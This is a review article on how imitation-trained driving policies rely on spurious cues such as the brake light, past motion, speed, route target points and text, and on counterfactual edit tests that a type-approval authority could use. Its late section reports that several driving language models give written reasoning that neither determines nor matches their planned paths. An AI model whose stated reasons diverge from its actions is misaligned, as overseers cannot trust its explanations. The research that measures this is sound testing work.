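# Testing learned driving policies for reliance on spurious features in vehicle type approval

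## What is a spurious feature, and why would a driving policy rely on one?

A spurious feature is something in a learned system's input that accompanied the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on it. In automated driving, the learned system is a driving policy, which turns sensor data and the state of the vehicle into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Many such policies come from imitation learning, in which engineers record an expert, usually a human driver, and train a neural network to reproduce the expert's behavior. A network trained this way can learn to brake for a roadside object because drivers happened to slow down near it, or to brake because the car was already braking a moment ago. Its plans look right as long as the object and the real reason for slowing down occur together. In much of the world, a public authority must certify a type of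 vehicle before anyone may sell it. Researchers and regulators have so far worked largely separately on whether that authority could test for this kind of dependence.

### Imitation as prediction

In its basic form, behavioural cloning, imitation learning is ordinary supervised prediction. The training set D consists of pairs (s, a), where s is a situation (camera images, a map, the positions of other road users, the car's own speed) and a is the action the expert took in it. Training searches for the policy π with the smallest average error over those pairs:

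min over π of E[ ℓ(π(s), a) ], with (s, a) drawn from D

Here the loss ℓ measures the gap between the policy's action and the expert's. *Sequence of Expert* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states the objective in this form and calls imitation the mainstream industrial approach. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mercedes-Benz and German universities, still describes imitation as dominant because it scales to very large recordings of human driving.

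The loss formula does not include the expert's reasons for acting. If a pedestrian and some by-product of braking predict the brake pedal equally well, a policy that uses either one gets the same loss, so training does not favor the pedestrian. Testing the policy on held-out recordings does little to reveal this, because they come from the same drivers under the same conditions and the by-product predicts braking just as well there. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) therefore treats low error on held-out data as necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability.

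### The brake light and the previous action

The standard account of what goes wrong comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Causal confusion is the state of an imitating policy that responds to correlates or effects of the expert's action instead of its causes. (The body of the paper mostly uses the term "causal misidentification" for the same thing.)

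Their example compares two networks of identical design. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on the instant the driver brakes. Both models reach a low training loss, but only model B drives well on the road, because model A brakes only when the light is on. When a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that is not yet braking, the light is off, so model A does not brake. The example is an illustration, not a road trial, but it shows an odd but characteristic sign of the problem, which is that the model with more information drives worse.

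De Haan and colleagues then produced the effect on purpose in five simple control tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, they added the expert's previous action to the input, which in the Atari games meant drawing a small number on the screen. In the other version, they replaced it with random noise or left the image unchanged. The networks and demonstrations were the same, and every policy reached almost zero error on held-out expert data. Policies without the extra information approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations to get there or never did. In Pong, the policy with the previous action had lower held-out error but scored lower in play, so an engineer who chose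 between the two by held-out error would have picked the worse one.

For driving, de Haan and colleagues cited results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, published in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). The expert was the game's own navigation system, recorded over 2.5 million frames. Wang and colleagues trained networks with and without a drawing of the car's own recent path in the input, and ran each network ten times, for about ten minutes, at each of eight places that were not in the training data. De Haan and colleagues reprinted the two rows of results for an overhead view that turns with the car. The original paper also includes a version with north always at the top.

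| Overhead view | Own past path in input? | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Turns with car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| North-up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |
| North-up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |

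Perplexity measures how badly the network predicts the expert, so lower is better. An intervention occurs when the game takes over after the car has been stuck for 30 seconds. In both views, the network with the history predicts the expert better but drives worse on every measure. The direction of these differences is more reliable than their sizes, because the spreads are wide and the columns do not agree with each other. A rate of 1.30 interventions per 100 metres would mean one about every 77 metres, which is hard to reconcile with a distance of 268.95 if that figure is in metres. Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting to the expert's data, whereas de Haan and colleagues read the same rows as strong evidence of causal confusion. The comparison is consistent with either explanation, because it is between separately trained networks and does not show how one network's plan would change if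 someone altered only the history.

De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy with two stages. If the input consists of n separate variables, each of which may or may not cause the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. In the first stage, they train one network instead of a separate policy for each graph. The network receives the input and a string G of n ones and zeros, where each zero blanks out the corresponding variable. They draw G at random during training, so the trained network contains a policy for every candidate graph.

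The second stage chooses among the candidate graphs in one of two ways. The first is to collect the situations in which the candidate policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do, and score each graph by its agreement with the expert's answers. The second is to let the policies act, using one graph per episode, and score each graph by the reward it earns. Since 2ⁿ graphs are too many to try, a linear regression on the scores estimates how much each variable helps or hurts.

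On MountainCar and Hopper, the second route, policy execution, found the true causes within tens of episodes. Asking the expert worked partly there and failed on the Atari games. The method also requires variables that each stand for one thing. For the games, the researchers had to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. When they deliberately mixed MountainCar's variables together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They did not test the remedy on driving, where it would face a difficulty because finding the wrong graphs by running them is possible only in simulation.

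De Haan and colleagues could not identify the causes of an expert's actions in MountainCar from recordings alone. The two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, while an irrelevant variable shared 0.654 bits, more than one of the real causes. A standard causal-discovery test measures how much information each variable adds once the previous state and action are known. By that measure, all three variables fell below 0.03 bits because the previous state almost determines the current one, so the test would have identified none of them as a cause.

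### Seeing and setting

A small diagram makes the problem exact. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, a method from the carmaker Geely for auditing finished planners, use three variables: the context C (weather, road layout, traffic density, the habits of whoever collected the data), the scene S as the car perceives it, and the plan Y. The arrows are

C → S, C → Y, S → Y.

The scene influences the plan, as it should. But the context influences both, which opens a second connection between them, Y ← C → S, along which no influence of the scene on the plan travels. An imitating policy fits P(Y | S), the probability of an action given that a certain scene *occurs*. What one would like it to fit is P(Y | do(S)), the probability of the action if somebody *set* the scene to S and left the context as it was. Written out as sums over contexts, the two differ in a single term:

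P(Y | S) = Σ P(Y | S, c) · P(c | S)

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, c) · P(c)

In an invented example, one recorded frame in ten comes from a street near a school. Mailboxes appear in 90% of the school frames and 10% of the others. Drivers pay no attention to mailboxes, and they slow down in 80% of school frames and 10% of the others. In the recordings, drivers slow down in 45% of the frames with a mailbox and about 11% of those without one, because a frame with a mailbox is more likely to come from near a school. If a road crew put up and took down mailboxes at random, a mailbox would no longer be evidence of a school, and drivers would slow down in 17% of frames with or without one. A policy whose only input was the mailbox would slow down about four times as often when one was present, and it would predict the recorded drivers as well as that input allows.

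In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to build the second sum into training by averaging over a learned dictionary of driving contexts. This changes how a policy is made but does not show an outsider what a finished policy depends on.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) raises a serious objection to the causal reading. It points out that in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the supposedly hidden influence, the previous state and action, was in the recorded data. When nothing is hidden, P(Y | S) and P(Y | do(S)) are equal. In the example above, if the network receives both the school and the mailbox as inputs, plain cloning with unlimited data covering every combination would teach it that the mailbox adds nothing. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to limited data or a network too limited to represent the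 expert, made worse by feedback. Their example is a car at a yellow light. In the recordings, the previous action predicts the present one almost perfectly. If the car brakes once by mistake on the road, "brake" becomes part of its next input, and it keeps braking. If a policy errs at a rate of ε per step, its total error over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε, compared with Tε when an expert corrects it in the situations its own actions lead to.

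Spencer and colleagues seem right on the formal point, but their conditions are hard to meet on a road. A human driver hears a siren or makes eye contact with a cyclist, and the log contains neither. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, study such influences, which the expert perceives and the imitator does not, alongside noise hidden from both. They note that without further assumptions one generally cannot recover the expert's policy from the recordings. The logs also contain few frames that separate the brake light from the pedestrian, because these occur only at the onset of each braking manoeuvre, when the hazard is there and the light is still off. The dispute matters less for testing a finished policy than for training one, because on both accounts the policy's action depends on a feature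 that predicts well in the logs and badly in use.

### Cues that never failed in the training data

Some spurious cues accompany the expert's action only under certain conditions, while others accompany it throughout the training data. Guo and colleagues call these local and global cues. They built both kinds into an artificial planner that brakes for billboards only in sunny scenes but for mailboxes in sun, rain and darkness.

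*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) explains that training data usually come from several places and periods, and that a correlation that changes between them is more likely to be spurious than one that stays the same. This comparison works only if one knows which data came from which place and period. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show why in *ZIN*, using two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂, and an answer Y. In their pooled data, both features match Y in 63.75% of cases, X₁ alone in 11.25%, X₂ alone in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%.

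Two causal explanations fit these figures equally well. In the first, X₁ causes Y and matches it 75% of the time in both environments, while X₂ is an effect of Y and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, X₂ causes Y and matches it 85% of the time in both environments, while X₁ is the effect and matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Nobody can tell from the pooled data which explanation is correct, and Lin and colleagues prove that a rival explanation of this sort exists for any pooled data of the general kind they study. Environment labels make it possible to tell, because only the cause matches Y at the same rate in both environments.

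If X₂ in the first world instead matched Y 85% of the time in both environments, the environment labels would be useless because every rate would be the same in both. A universal cue presents this problem. If drivers had slowed near mailboxes in every city and every kind of weather, the recordings would fit both "drivers slow for mailboxes" and "drivers slow for something that always stands near mailboxes", and more recordings of the same kind would not separate the two explanations. Only outside information could separate them, such as an experiment that removes the mailbox or the knowledge that a box on the pavement cannot get in a car's way.

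Guo and colleagues tried a stability test of this type on their artificial planner, using 400 scenes in three environments. Only 11% of the dependencies it flagged were spurious, and it found 20% of all the spurious ones. It caught the billboard but missed the mailbox. It also flagged genuine causes, because the planner was sensibly more careful about pedestrians at night. Guo and colleagues designed the planner to contain a shortcut the test would miss, so the figures illustrate the logic but are little evidence of how common universal cues are in real policies. Even conditional cues may be hard to remove. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases in which the data determine which features are stable but, under a standard type of hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can find them.

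### Reliance is not yet harm

Reliance here means how much the plan changes when one feature changes and everything else stays fixed. It is a property of the policy, but the harm it causes also depends on the conditions in which the car drives. De Haan and colleagues note that relying on a correlate does no damage while those conditions match the ones in training, because the correlation still holds. The brake light is unusual because a policy that relies on it fails the first time the car has to start braking by itself. A policy that slows for mailboxes near schools could drive for years without incident, until a town removes its mailboxes or a developer puts a row of them along a fast road. The car then brakes unnecessarily when the cue appears without the hazard, and it may fail to brake when the hazard appears without the cue. A clean accident record before such a change is therefore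 weak evidence that the policy will avoid either error.

Some dependences that look suspicious are legitimate. A policy can properly use the car's own speed, for example, because stopping distance depends on it. The fault arises when the policy uses recent motion as a substitute for the reasons behind that motion. Canevaro and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a planner called Diffusion Planner lost nearly ten percentage points in simulated driving when it received additional data about the car's own state. Their own policy improved with such data. They had trained it by letting it drive in simulation and rewarding it for staying close to the recorded expert, which exposed it to the consequences of its own speed. For robot arms and similar tasks, *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that recent diffusion policies often make too little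 use of past actions. Copying the past is therefore something to check for in each policy, as are the other shortcuts that *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists, such as dependence on the target point of the route.

### Two ways of testing and two ways of approving

An open-loop test runs the policy on recorded data and scores its plan without carrying it out, usually by the plan's distance from what the expert did. The test is inexpensive and exactly repeatable. Its weakness is that every recorded frame shows the car where a competent driver put it, moving as that driver chose, so a plan that continues the current motion often scores well. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes an earlier planner that achieved competitive scores using only the car's own state, its past path and a navigation command, with no perception of its surroundings. Li and colleagues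 found that networks with the same design and data but different random initializations had almost indistinguishable open-loop losses, yet their driving performance differed substantially.

In a closed-loop test, in simulation or in a real vehicle, the policy's actions change what it encounters next. A simulator can either replay the other road users' movements from a recording (non-reactive) or have them respond to the car (reactive). On one set of scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark made from real drives, Canevaro and colleagues report that the score of the imitation planner PLUTO, run without its hand-written refinement step, drops from 88.89 to 78.11 when the other cars react. Diffusion Planner drops from 89.87 to 82.80, and their own policy from 90.38 to 86.51. They suspect that policies trained on recordings exploit regularities in how the other cars move, and that these regularities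 no longer hold once the cars react. Closed-loop testing comes closer to measuring harm, but only in the situations someone chose to simulate. If the mailbox and the school appear together in every scenario, a policy that relies on the mailbox would still pass.

Type approval is a public authority's certification, before sale, that a vehicle type meets the rules. The manufacturer submits the type, a technical service (a body that tests or audits on the authority's behalf) examines it, and the authority grants or refuses approval for every vehicle built to that type. The European Union, Britain and Japan use this system. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet federal safety standards and the authority checks afterwards by testing vehicles from the market, investigating defects and ordering recalls. The studies above examine driving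 policies, not approval, so we can only infer how a test for spurious features would fit each system. An approval authority could withhold its certificate until a given version of the software passed, and could ask for access to the network as part of the application. An authority that checks afterwards would need a test it could repeat on a car bought from a dealer, and it may not have access to the network.

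## Which misleading cues have driving policies been found to use?

The best-documented misleading cues are the car's recent motion, its current speed, the next point on its route and, in newer models, text. Unlike the mailbox in the earlier example, these inputs are relevant to choosing the right action, but the policy uses them wrongly. All the experiments below used research models or general-purpose language models, mostly in a simulator or on recorded drives. None tested a car on sale or traced a road accident to a misleading cue.

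### Cars that stop and do not start again

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The network received one camera image, the car's speed and a route command such as "take the next left". It learned to imitate an expert, a program with access to the exact position of every road user.

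In recordings of this kind, a stopped car is almost always still stopped in the next frame, because a wait at a red light lasts many frames and the driver moves off in only one. The network can therefore lower its training error by linking low speed to no throttle. Once the car stops under the network's control, that link tends to keep it stopped. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

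A failed test drive counted as inertia if the car had stood still, with no attempt to use the throttle, for at least eight seconds before the time limit ran out. The share of such failures grew with the amount of training data. In most conditions, and especially in dense traffic and unfamiliar surroundings, a network trained on 10 hours of data drove better than one trained on 100 hours. More recordings of the same kind contained more waiting, which strengthened the misleading link.

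The eight-second rule detects a symptom that a car would also show if it failed to recognize a green light. Codevilla and colleagues offer some support for their explanation with a partial remedy. They trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as to drive, so that it would depend less on the speed input. In a town and weather absent from training, the share of successful drives rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still got stuck. The extra task may also have improved the network's vision in general, so these gains do not measure how much inertia had reduced success. A more direct test would be to give a single trained network a false speed at a green light and see whether the car pulled away.

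The random seed used in training also affected behavior. Of two networks that differed only in their seed, one collided with other vehicles more often, while the other ran out of time more often because it tended to stop when there was no hazard. A test for inertia would therefore have to examine the exact network installed in the car, rather than another of the same design. Codevilla and colleagues also observed that their policy reacted better to vehicles whose model and color were more common in the training data.

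### Copying the previous action

A network that receives several successive camera frames can infer the car's recent motion from the differences between them, even without a speed reading. It can therefore learn to repeat the driver's previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls such a policy a copycat and gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. If the recording has ten frames a second and the wait lasts thirty seconds, the copycat is right in every frame except the one in which the driver pulls away. It scores almost perfectly on the recording, but in a real car it would never pull away.

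They use driving only as an illustration. Their experiments used six simulated robots, each controlled by a network that received the current observation and the one before it. To detect copying, they trained one small network on the expert's actions and another on the imitating policy's, each to predict the next action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a simulated humanoid, the mean squared error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the imitator. For a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, the errors were 0.098 and 0.030. The more predictable the imitator was relative to the expert, the lower its reward tended to be. Some of the HalfCheetah imitators never started to move, which is the same inertia problem found in driving.

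This test needs only a log of actions, so an outsider could apply it without access to the network. Applied to a car, it would raise false alarms. A car stuck at a green light is perfectly predictable no matter why it is stuck, and a policy that drives more smoothly than its human teacher would be mistaken for a copycat. The test can raise a suspicion, but confirming it would require changing the recorded past while holding the present scene fixed.

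As a remedy, Wen and colleagues propose training the policy against a second network that learns to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove much of what the policy needs to predict the current one, because the two are usually similar. They therefore penalize only the information about the previous action that the current action does not share.

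Those results are old, but researchers can still reproduce the effect. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing 15 Atari games. They trained imitating networks on either the normal recordings or a version with an indicator of the previous action added to the picture, as in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues. Averaged over eight networks per game, plain imitation scored lower with the indicator in all 15 games, with losses ranging from about 1% in Freeway to 64% in Demon Attack.

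Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tracked the players' eyes and added a term to the training loss that rewards the network for responding most strongly to the parts of the picture the player looked at. Averaged over the games, this raised the score above plain imitation by 13.0% in the normal version and 27.1% in the version with the indicator. The larger gain where there was a known misleading cue suggests that the gaze data made the networks rely less on that cue.

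Banayeeanzade and colleagues planted no cue in their driving tests. They chose 10 of the 44 tasks in Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA scenarios, because these seemed the most likely to cause causal confusion, and they collected 20 human drives for each. Gaze data improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones. This is weaker evidence than the Atari result, because gaze data could improve driving even if the policy had not relied on a misleading cue. They also state that their method does not address the copycat problem, probably because an indicator occupies one place on the screen, which a player can ignore, whereas past motion is spread across successive frames, so people cannot look away from it.

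### Planning from speed and acceleration

The preference for continuing the present motion leaves a car stuck at a light in a closed-loop test but can be an advantage in an open-loop one. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a study from Baidu, showed this with a planner that had no cameras, laser scanner or map. The planner was a small network that predicted the next three seconds of the car's path from only 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in four past frames, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right.

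They tested it on nuScenes, which contains about 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. Planners are usually scored on nuScenes by the average distance between their planned positions and the human driver's actual positions. The planner without sensors averaged 0.29 metres, while VAD, a leading camera-based planner at the time, averaged 0.37. VAD's planned paths collided with other road users slightly less often, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the researchers estimated that this difference amounted to two or three samples out of 4,819. They call their planner an impractical toy that could not drive in the real world.

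With past positions alone, its error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced this to 0.49, velocity to 0.35 and the command to 0.29. Researchers who use nuScenes commonly derive the command from the recorded future, so it hints at the answer. It is "left" if the human driver ended up more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds. VAD received the same kind of command, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but both planners' absolute errors look better than they should.

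Comparing two planners shows what the score can reward, but not what VAD itself depends on. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined that by changing the inputs of the trained VAD network. "Ego status" is the field's term for the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turning.

| Change to VAD's input | Average distance from human path (m) | Collisions (%) | Paths crossing the road edge (%) |
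|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| All cameras blank | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 |

The collision rate in the first row is higher than the one Zhai and colleagues give for VAD because the two studies computed collisions differently. When the camera images were blank, VAD detected no objects or road markings. Its planned path still moved only nine centimetres further from the human driver's on average, whereas a false speed input moved it by metres.

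The small average effect of blank cameras is stronger evidence than the sensitivity to speed, which is not a fault in itself because a car at half the speed covers less ground in three seconds. Despite that small average, blank cameras raised collisions by more than half and road-edge crossings by half, so VAD did use its cameras in some scenes.

A plan that continues the driver's present motion, which usually already reflects the driver's response to the scene, often scores well in open-loop tests. This known weakness is especially marked on nuScenes, where 73.9% of the data is straight driving. Li and colleagues found that a rule of going straight at the present speed had an average error of 0.83 metres. The camera-based planners UniAD and VAD had larger average errors, 1.03 and 1.25 metres, when they received no information about the car's own motion.

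Averaging error over all frames also favors a planner that hardly uses its cameras. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one frame of every hundred. A planner that ignores its cameras is off by 5 metres in that frame and by 0.3 metres in the other 99, for an average of about 0.35 metres. A planner that detects the pedestrian but is off by 0.4 metres in every frame gets a worse score.

Li and colleagues saw a similar result when they taught a simple planner of their own to recognize the road layout. Its distance error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, while the share of its paths that crossed the road edge fell from 4.26% to 2.60%. Counting collisions as well as distance did not solve the problem. UniAD's final step, which adjusts its path to avoid other road users, reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. The road-edge measure is also flawed. VAD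 scores best on it with its speed set to zero (last row of the table), because a path that goes nowhere cannot cross the road edge.

Researchers still use open-loop scores, although they accept that these scores have limits. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, compares leading models by their distance error on nuScenes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators rather than final evidence of driving quality.

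### Steering for the next point on the route

Closed-loop tests also contain shortcuts. The CARLA simulator can supply the route as a series of target points in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. These points are meant to tell the policy where to go, but *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) found that policies also used them to find the lane.

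The leading policies of the time had learned only from recordings of good driving, so small steering errors should have built up until the car left its lane. To find out why this did not happen, Jaeger and colleagues trained two versions of TransFuser, a widely used network that combines camera and laser data. One received target points, and the other received commands such as "turn right", which do not indicate where the lane is. The version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed from them, while the version with commands completed 56% and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre.

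That comparison involves separately trained networks, so Jaeger and colleagues also forced the car out of its lane and looked at the planned path. TransFuser and a second policy, LAV, planned paths towards the nearest target point. The recorded expert had always driven through these points, so steering towards one had always been right in training. Steering this way brings the car back to the centre of the lane when the next point is close, but makes it cut the corner when the point lies beyond a bend. In a test town at night, TransFuser and another policy, TCP, cut corners and drove into the opposing lane.

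In the TransFuser example, the network's map of the road was quite accurate when it planned the wrong path, but the part of the network that produced the path did not use this information. Jaeger and colleagues suspected a step that averages all the image features together and so discards their positions. When they replaced it with a step that keeps the positions, route completion rose from 84% to 93% and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Training on images from shifted and rotated viewpoints, paired with the corrected path, further reduced these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre. How strongly a policy relies on a cue therefore depends on the network's design as well as the data.

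A shortcut can be difficult to judge by its results. Relying on the target point improved the driving score in most places, so a tester who looked only at completed routes would have counted it as a strength. The evidence that this reliance can be dangerous comes from selected scenes, which show that the failure occurs but not how often. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* still lists the target point among the shortcuts of learned planners in 2026.

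### Text in place of camera images

Many recent driving models contain a language model. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and often text, usually writes out its reasoning about the scene, and then produces a path. The input text often states the car's speed, recent positions and route, so the model can take the same shortcut as VAD by relying on the car's motion as described in the text.

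Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a training set of about 50,000 nuPlan samples from which they could remove the images, the written reasoning or the text about the car and its route. They trained several versions of a seven-billion-parameter language model and tested each version on 14 types of scenario, with 200 scenarios per type. The scores below are for a three-second horizon, and higher is better.

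| What the model received and wrote in training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and text; wrote reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15 |
| Text only; wrote no reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45 |
| Images only; wrote reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58 |

The model without images drove as well as the complete one by both scores, although the text contained nothing about traffic lights or other road users. The low scores in the last row are weaker evidence, because that model did not receive the car's speed, which a planner needs. Song and colleagues also showed the complete model images from a different, contradictory scene, and its scores hardly changed (92.36 and 92.27). This rules out that the complete model depended on its images while the model without images had found another way to drive equally well.

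A blind model scored above 92 in this closed-loop test, so a high closed-loop score doesn't prove that a planner uses what it sees. The other road users replayed their recorded movements, and three seconds gives a car little time to go wrong when it starts on a course set by a competent driver. The test could detect loss of control, but evidently few of its situations required a planner to see in order to score well.

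Song and colleagues then changed the text but not the images. In 300 scenarios, they tested a version of the model with additional reinforcement learning on text that described the car as drifting sideways at a tenth of its forward speed. The end of the planned path moved by an average of 5.89 metres, 2.17 times as far as the drift itself would have carried the car. The model may have treated the drift as the start of a turn. The end of the path planned by GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model with no special training for the task, moved by 2.55 metres, or 1.35 times the drift.

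They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's past path, so that a merge from the left looked like a merge from the right. The planned manoeuvre changed direction too, both in their own model and in OmniDrive, whose designers had tried to reduce this kind of dependence. In every sample they inspected from their own model, the written reasoning still supported the correct direction, but the planned path went the other way. This is recent evidence that a planner can follow the car's past motion even when the camera images contradict it. Unlike the evidence from the test for copycats, it comes from a controlled change to the input.

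Other language-based models do depend on their images. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran four released models, AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, on recorded drives. Blanking the cameras moved their planned paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. These distances are measured from each model's own original path, so they are not comparable with the distances from the human path in the VAD experiment. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) also concludes that images and the car's past motion together dominate the path. In *DriveAction* (2025), a case study of OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4.1 found consistent patterns of error when the model lacked visual and language information. There the model answered questions about driving decisions, and such answers may depend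 on different inputs than a path does.

Whether a policy ignores its cameras therefore depends on the particular model and its training, and one cannot infer it from the presence of a language model. A large change in the planned path when the cameras are blanked is only modest reassurance. It shows that the path depends on something in the images, but that could be a billboard rather than a pedestrian.

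### Reasons that do not determine the path

Reading a model's written explanation of why the car braked may be an easier way to find misleading cues, but only if the planned path depends on what the text says. Manalu and colleagues tested this by editing each model's reasoning and having the model plan again from the same images. They replaced the stated decision with a wrong one, negated it, or deleted the reasoning. Because a model might react to any change of wording, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect. The table gives the average shift of the path in metres.

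| Model and test data | Wrong decision | Decision negated | Reasoning deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.450 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.178 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.219 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.005 | 3.28 |

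For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of some text matters more than its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless characters had a similar effect to deleting it. ORION's design partly explains this, because its planner receives an internal summary from the language model rather than the written words. Alpamayo-1.5 does respond to the text's meaning, but even a wrong decision in the text moved its path less than a fifth as much as blank cameras did. Alpamayo-R1 has the same architecture and lacks only a final stage of reinforcement learning, so that stage may have strengthened the connection between text and path in Alpamayo-1.5.

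*CausalDriveBench* reports an even weaker connection between a model's stated reasoning and the path it plans. When given reasoning that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene, the model planned nearly identical paths as long as it had either the images or the car's past motion. Song and colleagues also found that their model's scores barely changed when they replaced its stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene.

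Manalu and colleagues then checked whether the unedited reasoning at least described the path correctly. When AutoVLA's reasoning gave a direction, left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. The same was true in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, no better than chance. The Alpamayo figures may exaggerate the problem because the reasoning from those models often describes small manoeuvres, such as a nudge to the left around a stopped truck. On a road that bends to the right, a car can nudge left and still end up to the right of where it started. The editing experiments do not have this weakness, so they give better reason to doubt that the text explains the path.

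The text can itself become a misleading cue. *GridDriver* (2026) describes a planner tested on nuScenes with the text altered but the images unchanged. In 2,691 frames in which the car was already moving, generic explanatory text lengthened the planned three-second path by an average of 0.07 metres when the planner also received data on the car's own motion, and by 0.14 metres when it did not. The researchers suspect that the planner learned to associate explanatory sentences with setting off, because in the training data such sentences often followed a signal to proceed. The shifts are small, but the researchers also warn, based on examples with text about clearance, that language can override what the cameras show.

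## How can a test change one cue in the input and read the change in the plan?

If a planner's written reasons are a poor guide to its path, a tester can change the planner's input and check whether the path changes. Li and colleagues did this by giving VAD a false speed, and the same approach works for a pedestrian, a parked van or the light. The tester makes a counterfactual edit, a controlled change to one element of a recorded scene, and runs the same policy on the original and edited scenes. The distance between the two plans measures the policy's reliance on that element.

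This paired test needs only the policy's inputs and outputs. The tester must be able to feed recorded images into the driving software, which isn't possible just by driving the car. Describing the change in words can't replace changing the images, because text had little effect on the path in *CausalDriveBench*.

### From one recorded frame to two plans

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the paired test to six published driving policies. They chose nuScenes frames with a pedestrian roughly 5 to 15 metres ahead, usually in or near the car's path. Some of the policies use several cameras, but they edited only the front image, so they kept only frames in which no other camera showed the pedestrian. That left 88 frames from Boston and 148 from Singapore.

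To remove the pedestrian, they projected the person's recorded position into the image, then used one network to trace the outline and another to fill it with plausible background. For the one policy that also uses a laser scanner, they deleted the laser points that fell on the pedestrian.

Yang and colleagues then checked the edits with an object detector that was not part of any of the six policies. It found the pedestrian in 100% of the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones, where something that looked like a person remained. To estimate whether the filled-in patch itself affects the plan, which a detector cannot show, they pasted similar patches onto empty road. These patches moved the plans by 5 to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did, so most of the measured effect comes from the pedestrian.

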